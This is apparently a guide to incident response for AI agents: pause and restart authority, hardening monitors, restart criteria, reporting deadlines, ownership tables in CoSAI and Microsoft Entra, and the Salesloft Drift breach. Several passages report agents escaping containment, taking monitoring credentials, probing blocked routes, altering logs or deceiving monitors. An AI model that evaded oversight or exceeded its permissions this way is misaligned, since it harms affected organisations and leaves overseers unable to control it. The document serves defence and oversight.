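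It's less clear who should give the order. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies want executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they have been informed of the risks. It makes sense for an executive to approve a restart, which can usually wait until morning. But a pause is often urgent, and containment will be slower if the on-call engineer has to find an executive overnight.

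Advance approval would avoid this problem. The executive would approve the control policy, and the on-call engineer or the software would then act without asking again. CISA appears to favour something similar for attacks carried out with AI agents. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported on 3 December that the agency had found such intrusions across government and critical infrastructure and was urging tighter access controls and advance authorisation. Human attackers are behind these intrusions, so they aren't control incidents, but defenders also need to act on them before a meeting can take place.

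### Monitors that an agent may attack

The agencies tell developers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Monitoring software can have both. During the July intrusion, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's monitoring tool. A monitor should therefore run under an account that no agent can reach and write its logs to storage that no agent can change. Another system should page someone if the logs stop arriving, since an attacked monitor may just stop sending them.

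Validating a monitor means finding out what it misses. AI companies rely heavily on models for monitoring because people can't read all the data. According to Johnson, METR president Chris Painter told Congress in October that leading AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain models in tests.

A second monitor helps less if it tends to miss the same incidents as the first. If two monitors each miss 10% of incidents and their errors are independent, only 1% get past both. If both use the same model and the same text deceives them, as many as 10% may get past. The team should plant test cases and count how many both monitors miss, because separate scores don't reveal this overlap. A simple rule in ordinary software, such as an alert for any connection outside the permitted list, is a better second monitor than another copy of the first, because an agent's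 argument that the connection is harmless has no effect on it.

Johnson writes that the agencies caution against relying solely on AI to monitor and restrain models, but the passage quoted is about red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The agencies recommend that both people and AI systems test the controls before deployment. They recommend using AI for red-teaming only where actions outside the test's scope could not harm critical systems. This condition is sensible because the red-team agent may itself cause a control incident.

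The agencies also recommend partnering with independent external auditors. Critics cited by Johnson complain that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too much on a small group of little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the two companies don't use established incident response firms. After a serious control incident, a company would probably need both, because an incident response firm knows how to preserve a disk and trace an intruder, while METR has more experience of judging why a model acted as it did.

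### Evidence of what nobody asked for

The fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. After a suspected control incident, investigators want to know what the agent did, as they would after an ordinary intrusion, but they also have to show that nobody told the agent to do it.

Responders therefore need the instructions, task description and permissions exactly as they were during the run. A company that keeps only the latest version of an agent's instructions can't show what an earlier version allowed. They should also save everything the agent read, including messages from other agents. If part of this record is missing, the report should give the cause as "no instruction found", which is a weaker conclusion than "uninstructed".

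Someone should also record when staff first saw an alert, when they confirmed an incident, and when they established what data it involved. These times have little technical value, but legal deadlines can depend on them.

### Conditions for starting again

For recovery, the agencies recommend that developers verify and strengthen containment before any agent resumes work. OpenAI's failed restart in July shows why repairing the known flaw is not enough.

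A restart form could require five entries:

1. The limit that failed, and the evidence for how it failed.
2. The change to that limit, and the result of a test that tried to get around it.
3. A search for accounts, files and scheduled tasks left by earlier agents.
4. At least one new restriction that would still hold if the repair failed.
5. The remaining risk, and the signature of the person who accepts it.

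The fourth entry is probably the most useful, because the team can complete it without understanding the agent's behaviour. If an agent got through a software server, the company could also remove the outgoing network connection. The executive who signs can then weigh the drawbacks of that restriction against the chance that the investigators got the cause wrong.

### Near-misses

A control near-miss is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but didn't become one. The agencies recommend defining indicators and severity scores for near-misses as well as incidents.

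The failed attempts to get out through OpenAI's rebuilt server, shortly before an agent succeeded, were a warning of this kind. If a team counts a blocked attempt as a near-miss rather than a success for its controls, someone has to ask what the agent was trying to do and what it might try next.

A network gateway might block 2,000 requests a day, nearly all of them to harmless websites that nobody had added to the permitted list. If each block paged someone, the on-call team would soon start ignoring the pages. The company could instead record a near-miss only when an agent tries a second route after a block, uses a credential nobody gave it, or tries to alter a log. It could review the other blocks as weekly counts for each agent and model version. A sudden rise after a model update would be a reason to investigate, even if every attempt failed.

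Responders also need to look at what happened before the block. Suppose an agent tries a colleague's password and the login fails. The failed login is a near-miss, but if the agent found the password by opening a file outside its task, a control incident had already happened.

### What about the victims?

The practices are written mainly for the organisation whose agent caused the incident. Parnes (2026) criticises this focus in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article of 3 December whose summary describes victims as "dangerously exposed".

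The agencies' practices address victims. The second includes creating a channel through which outsiders can report incidents and send information, and the eighth is to coordinate with affected parties. If every developer followed both, a company that found an agent on its servers could report it to the developer and expect a response.

The criticism still applies because both practices depend on the developer. They are voluntary, and they help only once somebody knows whose agent it was. Hugging Face did not know this for a week after containment. The agencies also place coordination in the final stage, after recovery. Although they say organisations should consult the practices throughout an incident, a team that follows the list in order could restart its agents before it calls the victim. A runbook should put that call immediately after containment.

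The victim needs a runbook of its own. In its readiness questions, SANS asks whether a company's plan for a breach caused by a vendor's internal test says whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its customers. The request to the agent's operator could include:

- a list of every action on the victim's systems, with times and network addresses
- every credential and file the agent obtained, and where copies remain
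- confirmation that the run has stopped, and that no other agent has the same access
- the relevant part of the agent trace, saved before anyone deletes it

The victim should replace its credentials without waiting for the answers. It may also have a legal duty to report the breach, even if someone else's agent caused it by accident.

### From voluntary notice to legal deadlines

The ninth practice is to notify the government. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation from the May workshop, distinguishes incident reporting from information sharing. Developers, researchers and governments share information continuously to learn from one another, whereas an incident report is a formal notice to a designated authority about an event that meets set criteria. Discussing an incident with other developers therefore does not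 fulfill a company's duty to report it.

The table gives the main deadlines as they stand in early December 2026.

| Law | Who reports | First deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisation responsible for the personal data | 72 hours | In force |
| NIS2 | Larger organisations in important sectors, such as energy and health | 24 hours | In force through national laws |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Model developer | Without undue delay | In force |
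| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider of the system | 15 days, or sooner for the gravest cases | High-risk rules postponed to December 2027 or later |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier model developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier model developer | 72 hours | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

Most companies that use agents need to prepare mainly for the first two laws. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines a breach to include the accidental loss or disclosure of personal data, so the cause can be an attacker, an agent or an employee who named the wrong folder. The company must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to people is high, the company must also tell them without undue delay. European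 regulators consider a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data.

NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires reporting of significant incidents, meaning those that cause or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others. An early warning is due within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report one month after that notification. Each EU country applies the directive through its own law, so the authority that receives the reports and some details vary.

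One of the EU AI Act's two reporting rules requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have also agreed to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and most other serious harm within 15.

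The other rule, Article 73, covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, and sets reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to delay the high-risk rules until December 2027 for most systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Because Article 73 depends on the high-risk classification, it will probably have little practical effect before then.

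The two US state laws concern the largest models and much more serious events. For example, SB 53 covers loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company that injured nobody would often fall outside these definitions. New York's RAISE Act will be similar but have a shorter deadline.

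US critical infrastructure companies may soon face a federal deadline for reporting cyber incidents. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) passed in 2022, but reporting won't become mandatory until CISA issues a final rule. Companies would then have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). September passed without a rule, and *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on 10 November that it was still awaiting White House review. CISA has meanwhile added fields to its incident form based on MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. ATT&CK can be used to describe how an agent entered a server, but it was not designed to explain why an agent exceeded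 its task.

### Do the EU's rules reach a test?

The European Commission may soon have to decide how far the AI Act applies to incidents during testing. Bloomberg reported on 4 December, according to Reuters, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. The Next Web reported at the time that some lawyers believe the Act's research exemption covers such tests.

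The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Its definition of real-world testing describes a deliberate trial, whereas an agent that escapes from a closed test reaches the real world by accident. This favours the companies when the model is unreleased, but their argument is weaker when customers already use it. The Commission's decision would not affect a victim's duties under the GDPR, so the victim should not wait for it.

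### One incident, with dates

In an invented example, a Belgian electricity supplier's customer-service agent has to send a large file to a colleague, but the mail system rejects it. At 02:10 on Tuesday 8 December 2026, the agent uploads the file to a public file-sharing website, although its instructions forbid outside storage. The file contains the bank details of 40,000 customers and notes on which homes depend on electrical medical equipment.

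A customer finds the file and calls at 09:00. The on-call engineer disables the agent at 09:20 and has the file removed. At 11:00 an investigator confirms what the file contained, and the company judges the incident significant under NIS2. The following deadlines, in Belgian time, count from 11:00.

| Latest date | Report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 9 December, 11:00 | NIS2 early warning | Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium |
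| Friday 11 December, 11:00 | NIS2 notification | Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium |
| Friday 11 December, 11:00 | GDPR notification | Belgian Data Protection Authority |
| Monday 11 January 2027 | NIS2 final report, if the notification went in on 11 December | Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium |

The company also has to tell its customers without undue delay, because the medical notes are sensitive and criminals could use the bank details. Counting from 09:00 would be safer, since a regulator might decide that the customer's call already made the breach reasonably certain. The company would lose two hours but avoid an argument about when the clock started.

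The supplier does not have to report under the AI Act, because a customer-service agent of this kind is not a high-risk system. It tells the developer of the underlying model on Thursday 10 December. If the developer has signed the code of practice and considers the disclosure a serious breach of fundamental rights, its first report is due by 25 December. If the developer considers it a serious cybersecurity breach, the report is due by 15 December. A cautious developer would use the earlier date, because it can correct the classification in a later report.

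California's SB 53 would probably not apply, since nobody died or was injured and the agent did not deceive the model's developer. New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. If, at 09:00 on Monday 4 January 2027, a large developer discovered an incident that met New York's criteria, its report would be due by 09:00 on Thursday 7 January, at least a week before California's deadline for the same discovery.

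The early warning is the shortest report but may be the hardest to write. Under NIS2, it should indicate whether the supplier suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and after 24 hours the supplier may not know whether the agent had read hostile text. The supplier should report the upload, name the agent as the immediate source and say that the underlying cause is unknown. It can add the investigators' findings in Friday's notification.

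## Who owns an agent and who is on call for it

In the Belgian example, the on-call engineer disabled the agent 20 minutes after a customer called. To do that, the engineer had to be on duty, know which agent had uploaded the file, and have an account with permission to switch that agent off. A company can list an "owner" for every agent without arranging any of this. The owner may be a department head who can't log in to the system that runs the agent, or a developer who doesn't know whether the business could manage without it overnight.

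The word "owner" can refer to four separate powers:

- answering for the agent's purpose, including the tasks and data it may have
- keeping it running, which means maintaining its software, instructions and credentials
- stopping it in an emergency
- approving its restart

The agent owner holds the first power and engineers usually hold the second. More people should be able to stop an agent than to restart it, because a stop may be urgent and a restart can usually wait for someone outside the team that runs the agent. In a small company one person may hold several of these powers, but responders still need to know which ones that person holds.

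### Who could halt a system, and how fast

In March 2026, ISACA (2026), a professional association for auditors, security staff and related professions, published early results from a poll of more than 3,400 people. When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. Among the 681 European respondents, 59% did not know and 21% said half an hour or less, according to SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026).

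These figures probably overstate the number of companies without a procedure. Many respondents work in audit or privacy and would never stop a system themselves, so some may not know that their company has a well-tested off switch. But auditors ought to know whether a written procedure exists, and IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reported that 39% of respondents to the full poll did not know whether their organisation had a documented shutdown process. The 32% who gave an answer under an hour were also stating a belief that only a drill can confirm.

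The poll also asked who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm. Respondents most often named the board or executives (28%), followed by the chief information or technology officer (18%) and the chief information security officer (13%). Another 20% did not know. Even if the board is responsible for the harm, someone else has to be on call to stop the agent. ISACA argues that a company should be able to state quickly who can halt an AI process, under what conditions and how fast.

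A named owner also can't explain an agent's actions without records. *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the six cyber agencies' joint guidance, lists accountability as one of five kinds of risk. In its example of agents that share payment approvals, naming an owner for every agent would not reveal which one caused the error. The agencies also note that some agents can create sub-agents for parts of a task. A sub-agent should have the same owner and stop procedure as the agent that created it, or a responder may stop one and leave the other running.

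### CoSAI's table for incidents

Companies often divide this work using a responsibility table, or RACI. The responsible person (R) does the task, and the accountable person (A) makes the final decision and answers for it. Others give advice (consulted, C) or receive updates (informed, I). CoSAI's incident response framework includes two such tables, the first of which covers the response itself.

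| Activity | Incident commander | AI/ML engineer | Legal and compliance | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | A | R | I | I |
| Technical investigation | C | A, R | I | I |
| Take the model offline | A | R | C | I |
| External communications | C | I | A | R |
| Post-mortem report | A | R | C | C |

The table has no column for the SOC analyst, who usually sees the alert first. Under a literal reading of the first row, the analyst would have to wake an engineer to declare an incident. It would be faster to let any on-call responder declare one and have the commander confirm or cancel it.

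In the second row, the engineer both carries out the investigation and is accountable for it. This is reasonable for a fault in the model, but an engineer who built the agent would be investigating their own work. An injection also needs somebody who can trace an attacker. The commander should have more than an advisory role in the investigation, because the same engineer may be needed for containment.

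The third row separates the decision to take a model offline from the work of doing it. This is sensible during the day, but at night it requires two people, and possibly a lawyer to consult, unless the commander has approved the step in advance. The model is also the wrong unit to take offline in many incidents. Ten agents may use one model, so taking it offline stops all of them, but a thief who holds one agent's token can still use that token.

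The legal team makes the final decision on external communications, and the communications team does the work. This suits a press statement, but the call to an affected organisation should have its own row, with the incident commander accountable.

In the last row, the commander is accountable for the post-mortem and the engineer is responsible for writing it. The agent owner is not listed, even though post-mortems often recommend changes to the agent's task or permissions that the owner has to accept.

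The table doesn't assign revocation or restart to anyone, although elsewhere in the framework CoSAI tells responders to revoke leaked keys and to get leadership's approval at important stages of recovery. CoSAI presents the table as an example to adapt, so a company can add both activities.

### CoSAI's table for the SOC

The second table divides the work of maintaining runbooks among six groups. It assigns the tasks as follows, not counting groups that only give advice or receive updates.

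| Task | Responsible | Accountable |
|---|---|---|
| Define the runbook structure | Security architects | Security architects |
| Implement workflow steps | SOC | SOC |
| Integrate runbooks into SOAR | SOC | Nobody |
| Maintain authentication details | SOC | IT operations |
| Control versions and revocation | Nobody | Security architects |
| Define severity, impact and priority | SOC | Product managers |
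| Share runbooks with trusted groups | Security architects | SOC |
| Apply digital signatures and data markings | Security architects | Nobody |

The first two rows are clear because in each, one group both does the task and is accountable for it. In the third, the SOC connects runbooks to the SOAR system, but nobody is accountable for keeping the connections working. If one breaks, the company may find out only when an automated response fails.

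"Authentication details" are the credentials that a runbook uses to log in to other systems. They are separate from the agent's own credentials, but if they have expired, an automatic step that cancels the agent's tokens will fail. A monthly test of the runbook's login would be a sensible task for the SOC, with IT operations accountable for the result.

In the fifth row, "revocation" means withdrawing an outdated runbook, not an agent's keys. Security architects are accountable for this task but nobody performs it, so an analyst could open an old version that tells them to call an engineer who has left the organization.

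Product managers make the final decision on severity. They know how an outage would affect customers, but they may also be reluctant to give incidents in their own product a high severity. One remedy is to let the SOC raise the severity at any time and let the product manager lower it only after containment.

The row on sharing is complete, but the last row lists nobody as accountable for signing runbooks. This is a security weakness because the software that runs a runbook can use its signature to detect unauthorised changes.

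The missing letters may simply be oversights. Even so, a company that copied both tables would have nobody assigned to cancel an agent's credentials during an incident. These rows would fill the main gaps:

| Task | Responsible | Accountable | Consulted | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one agent | SOC analyst on duty | Incident commander, through advance approval | Nobody beforehand | Agent owner, engineers |
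| Revoke its credentials | SOC analyst or on-call identity administrator | Incident commander | Engineer, if other systems share the key | Agent owner |
| Restart it | Engineer | A named approver outside the engineering team | Agent owner, incident commander | SOC |

### Sponsors and owners in Microsoft's Entra

Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, the part of Entra that manages agents' accounts, separates some of these powers in software. An Entra "sponsor" is a business representative who answers for the agent's purpose, and so is the agent's owner in the ordinary sense. An Entra "owner" is a technical administrator, and a "manager" is the person the agent reports to in the company's hierarchy. The table is based on the permissions Microsoft describes, with one later correction.

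| | Sponsor | Owner | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every agent identity need one? | Yes | No | No |
| Can a group hold the role? | Yes, some types | No | No |
| Disable the agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Re-enable it | No | Yes | No |
| Manage its credentials | No | Yes | No |

The correction concerns the fourth row. Microsoft's documentation used to state that sponsors could both enable and disable agents. Microsoft removed the reference to enabling on 4 September, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a page on an independent site that tracks changes to the documentation. *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026) shows the same change in the instructions for sponsors. A sponsor who disables an agent by mistake now has to ask an owner or an administrator to restore it. A runbook from before September may therefore assign the restart to a sponsor who can't do it.

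This arrangement suits an emergency because a sponsor can stop the agent but can't restart it. However, it doesn't enforce separate approval for a restart, because an Entra owner can both stop and restart the agent. An owner can also be a software account, so an automatic management tool could in principle re-enable an agent that a responder has just disabled. Responders should know about any such tool before they rely on disabling the agent.

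Under Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities*, sponsors also decide during an incident whether the agent's behaviour is expected and authorise its suspension. A sponsor such as a head of customer service is well placed to make that judgement but hard to reach at 3 a.m., and a SOC analyst who is neither sponsor nor owner can't disable the agent.

The company could give analysts the Agent ID Administrator role, but that would let them manage and re-enable every agent. A narrower solution is to make the SOC's on-call group a second sponsor of each agent, since every member of a sponsoring group gets the sponsor's rights. For new assignments, Microsoft (2026) accepts only Microsoft 365 groups and groups whose membership is set by automatic rules. But analysts could then also change the agent's sponsors or delete it, though an owner can reverse the deletion. The company should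 note in the ownership record that the business sponsor is still responsible for the agent's purpose.

### What the off switch reaches

Disabling an agent in Entra stops it from getting new tokens but may not cancel the ones it already has. Microsoft says that existing tokens for ordinary applications registered in Entra stay valid until they expire. That normally takes 60 to 90 minutes, according to Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026), although Microsoft can cut some supported applications off from its own Graph service within minutes. If agent identities behave like ordinary applications, an agent that an analyst disables at 03:12 could keep working until 04:42, so the analyst also has to end the agent's running process or block its tools.

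Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes three levels at which a company can stop agents. A sponsor, owner or administrator can disable one agent. An Agent ID Administrator can disable a blueprint, which blocks every agent created from it. A Conditional Access Administrator can use access policies to block all agent identities in the company, but Microsoft warns that existing agents may then fail.

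Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* recommends running these company-wide policies in a report-only mode before enforcing them. An on-call administrator won't have time for that during an incident, so the company should create and test the policies beforehand. It also needs another way to stop some agents from earlier versions of Microsoft's tools. These agents have ordinary application accounts instead of agent identities, so a block on all agent identities would miss them.

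The policies may also fail to stop some newer agents. Simform, a consultancy that builds agents for clients, says the policies affect agents made in Microsoft's Copilot Studio only when they run in Teams. If so, a company's customer-service agent on a public website would keep running after the block. A drill that sends a harmless request through each channel after the block would show which ones still work.

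### When a sponsor leaves

If nobody names a sponsor when creating an agent, its creator usually becomes the sponsor. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes an automatic transfer to the sponsor's manager when the sponsor leaves the company. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* also describes an automatic transfer, but the company has to set up workflows to notify anyone about it. Without those workflows, the manager becomes accountable for an agent they may never have heard of, and the agent keeps its permissions.

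The transfer may not always happen. Microsoft's instructions for those workflows list "Transfer agent identity sponsorships to manager" as a task that an administrator selects. Simform concludes that sponsorship moves only if an administrator has added this task and the company directory lists the sponsor's manager. In its example, a finance manager builds an agent in March and resigns in September. Her manager left in June and her manager field is blank, so the agent continues under her name after she leaves.

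A company can find out in an afternoon what its own systems do when an agent's sponsor leaves. An administrator makes a test employee the sponsor of a harmless agent, runs the normal leaving procedure for that employee, and checks who the sponsor is afterwards and whether anyone received a message. The administrator then repeats the test with no manager listed for the employee.

Even a successful transfer only changes a name in a directory, so the new sponsor should have to confirm the agent's purpose and permissions within, say, two weeks. If nobody confirms, the company could first remove the agent's ability to change anything, then disable it. That will occasionally interrupt useful work, but if anyone still needs the agent, an owner will come forward quickly.

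### Salesloft Drift: three kinds of owner

When an agent comes from a vendor, people in different companies hold the four powers. Drift is an AI chatbot from Salesloft, which sells software to sales teams. Companies put the chatbot on their websites and connected it to their Salesforce accounts, where many of them keep customer records. Drift held an access token for each connection.

Intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They later got into Drift's cloud systems and took its customers' tokens, which they used in August to copy data from Salesforce. The attack affected more than 700 organisations, according to SC Media's *Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks affected by Salesloft Drift attack campaign*.

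The dates below cover one customer, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, and the companies that could cut off access. They come from Cloudflare (2025), Salesforce's *Security Advisories* (2025), and Google's account of the attack, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025).

| Date in 2025 | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|
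| 12–17 August | Attackers | Enter Cloudflare's Salesforce account, study it and copy the text of its support cases |
| 20 August | Salesloft, with Salesforce | Revoke Drift's Salesforce tokens for all customers |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft | Notify Cloudflare |
| 25 August | Cloudflare | Starts its own full investigation and removes all Salesloft software |
| 28 August | Google | Announces that it has revoked Drift's email tokens and disabled the connection |
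| 28 August | Salesforce | Disables all other Salesloft connections |
| 2 September | Cloudflare | Notifies its own customers |
| 7 September | Salesforce | Restores Salesloft's connections, except Drift |

Cloudflare could have disconnected Drift from its own Salesforce account at any time, but it had no reason to. Salesloft and Salesforce could stop every connection at once, and the FBI says that their action on 20 August ended the attackers' access to Salesforce through the app. By then, the attackers had already finished copying Cloudflare's data. The final copying took just over three minutes on 17 August. Nobody told Cloudflare until 23 August, and that delay mattered because revoking a token doesn't invalidate passwords and keys that a thief has already copied. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen support cases and replaced them all. It saw no sign that anyone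 had misused them.

The first revocation also covered only Salesforce. Drift had separate tokens for customers' Google email, and on 9 August attackers had used some of them to read email in a very small number of accounts. Larsen and colleagues confirmed this on 28 August and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. A customer that kept a list of everything its chatbot could access would not have had to wait for that advice.

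Elastic, which makes search software, received no notice that the attack had affected it. It investigated anyway because it used Drift, and found one email account that the attackers might have read. Some messages in it contained credentials that might still have worked, so Elastic warned the customers concerned. Not receiving a notice was weak evidence of safety, so a public report about a vendor should be enough to start the runbook.

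The restart involved different people. Salesforce restored Salesloft's other connections after Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, independently checked the repairs (Salesforce, 2025). According to Salesloft's *Salesforce Integrations* (2025), each customer then had to reconcile its records, with Salesloft's help, before synchronisation could resume. Cloudflare reconnected its outside services one by one with new credentials.

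| Power | Who held it in the Drift case |
|---|---|
| Answer for its purpose | Each customer |
| Keep it running | Salesloft |
| Stop it | Salesloft, Salesforce, Google, or a customer for its own connection |
| Approve a restart | Salesforce for the platform, then each customer for its own data |

Salesforce's broad shutdown on 28 August cut customers off from Salesloft's other connections for ten days, although Salesloft had found no sign that those were compromised. Customers had to import contacts from files. The decision was defensible because Salesforce did not know how far the intrusion extended, and customers should expect similar shutdowns. In June 2026 Salesforce disabled another outside app, Klue Battlecards, to protect customers, according to its *Security Advisory* (2026). A company whose agent depends on a platform needs a way to work without it, because the platform's operator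 can disable the agent without asking.

### What to settle with a provider

CoSAI divides duties between providers and customers. Providers, which include model developers, agent developers and companies that host models, secure the model and the systems it runs on. Customers control the agent's prompts and data, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor compliance and detect incidents. This division is a useful starting point, but the Drift case shows a weakness in making customers responsible for detection. The attackers came in through a connection that customers had approved, and Salesloft was better placed than its customers to notice that hundreds of tokens had been stolen from its own systems.

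The division also leaves revocation unassigned, though CoSAI says that contracts must define each party's role in an incident. A contract for an agent should therefore require the provider to call a 24-hour security contact within a fixed time of revoking the customer's tokens for security reasons, and to preserve logs and list the credentials involved. A small customer may not be able to negotiate these terms with a large provider, but it can still subscribe to the provider's status page and have those messages go to the on-call responder instead of the purchasing department.

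Customers can also limit what an attacker can do with a stolen token. Cloudflare recommends restricting each connection to known network addresses and giving it the least access it needs. The attackers used rented cloud servers and the Tor anonymity network, so a rule that accepted only Salesloft's own addresses might have blocked them before anyone discovered the theft. Although the vendor had failed, Cloudflare wrote that it was responsible for the tools it selected, and selecting tools is the one power a customer can't pass to a provider.

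### One alert at 3 a.m.

A company's on-call arrangement determines who can stop an agent. Suppose an online shop has an agent that approves refunds. At 03:00 a monitor detects four refunds a minute, averaging $60 each, when the normal rate at night is one every ten minutes. The cause may be hostile instructions in customers' emails or a bad update. The refunds may also be legitimate, because the shop recalled a faulty kettle the evening before.

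The shop could send the alert to an analyst on the SOC's night shift, to the on-call engineer from the team that built the agent, or to a joint rotation, which alerts both an analyst and an engineer from a pool that covers all the company's agents. The times in the table are assumptions, based on the analyst being awake and the engineers being asleep.

| Arrangement | Who gets the first page | Time to stop | Refunds paid by then | Likely errors |
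|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC first | Analyst | 12 minutes, or 37 if the analyst has to page an administrator | $2,880 or $8,880 | Stops legitimate refunds, or mistakes a bad update for an attack |
| Product team first | The agent's own engineer | 30 minutes | $7,200 | Treats an attack as a bug, and overwrites evidence with a fix |
| Joint rotation | Analyst and pool engineer | 12 minutes, or 24 if both must agree | $2,880 or $5,760 | Each waits for the other, or the engineer doesn't know this agent |

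The case for the SOC is that somebody is already awake to respond quickly, and analysts have practice preserving logs. But that advantage disappears if the analyst lacks permission to stop the agent. Hugging Face's new rule of paging someone within minutes would not help a company in that position, whereas OpenAI now lets the person who answers its most severe alerts end the experiment.

The agent's engineer is the most likely to remember the kettle recall and recognise a bad update. That knowledge is worth waiting for when wrongly stopping the agent could hurt someone, for instance if it sends repair crews to gas leaks. Paging the product team first is also the natural choice for a company without a night shift, where any responder has to wake up. But it ties up more people as the number of agents grows. If 20 teams each run a six-person rotation, 120 people are on call one week in six.

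A joint rotation with the same schedule needs only 12 people. Its main benefit is that the search for an attacker and the examination of the agent can start at the same time, so it suits a company whose agents can do serious damage and whose alerts are often ambiguous. The company should let either person stop the agent alone, because requiring both to agree doubles the time in this example.

Alerting the SOC first is probably best for the refund agent. Waiting for the agent's own engineer takes 18 minutes longer, which costs $4,320 if the refunds are fraudulent. If a wrongful stop costs $500 in complaints and extra work, the analyst should stop the agent whenever the chance of fraud is above about 10%. The engineer can then find out about the recall while refunds are paused, and the customers who bought kettles get their money a few hours late.

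The analyst also has to turn off the refund tool first, because the agent makes refunds with a key from the shop's payment company, and disabling the agent's Entra identity would not cancel that key. If the refunds had instead depended on an Entra token that stayed valid for another 90 minutes, the delay could have cost another $21,600.

A SOC-first arrangement does not work for the SOC's own triage agent, because the SOC is both the product team and the team that has to take back the agent's work. Someone outside the SOC should approve that agent's restart.

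### A completed ownership record

The company should keep the record where responders can open it even if the agent's platform or the company's login system is down. This example record for the refund agent uses invented names and omits the phone numbers a real one would include.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Refund agent, production version |
| Purpose and limits | Approves refunds of up to $100 to the card used for the purchase. It may not change customers' bank details or create sub-agents. |
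| Answers for its purpose | Joan Petrie, head of customer service. Deputy: Samir Haddad |
| Keeps it running | Payments engineering, through its on-call rotation |
| May stop it without asking | Any SOC analyst on duty, the payments engineer on call, Petrie or Haddad |
| How to stop it | 1. Turn off the refund tool. 2. Revoke the payment company's key. 3. Disable the Entra identity. 4. End running jobs and cancel queued ones. |
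| Time to stop | 9 minutes in a night drill on 12 November 2026 |
| Credentials | Payment key: the SOC can revoke it, with immediate effect. Entra identity: the SOC group is second sponsor, and old tokens may last 90 minutes. |
| Records | Agent traces for 12 months. The SOC can read them at any hour. |
| While it is stopped | Refund requests wait for staff, who start at 08:00 |
| Approves a restart | Helen Marsh, finance director. Deputy: the chief operating officer. Nobody in payments engineering may approve it. |
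| Conditions for a restart | The incident commander has recorded the cause, or has recorded it as unknown and added a new restriction |
| Outside contacts | 24-hour security lines at the payment company and the model provider. Their status alerts go to the SOC. |
| If a named person leaves | The successor confirms this record before the company closes the old account. If there is no successor, Petrie's director takes over. |
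| Last check | 1 December 2026. Next check: 1 March 2027 |
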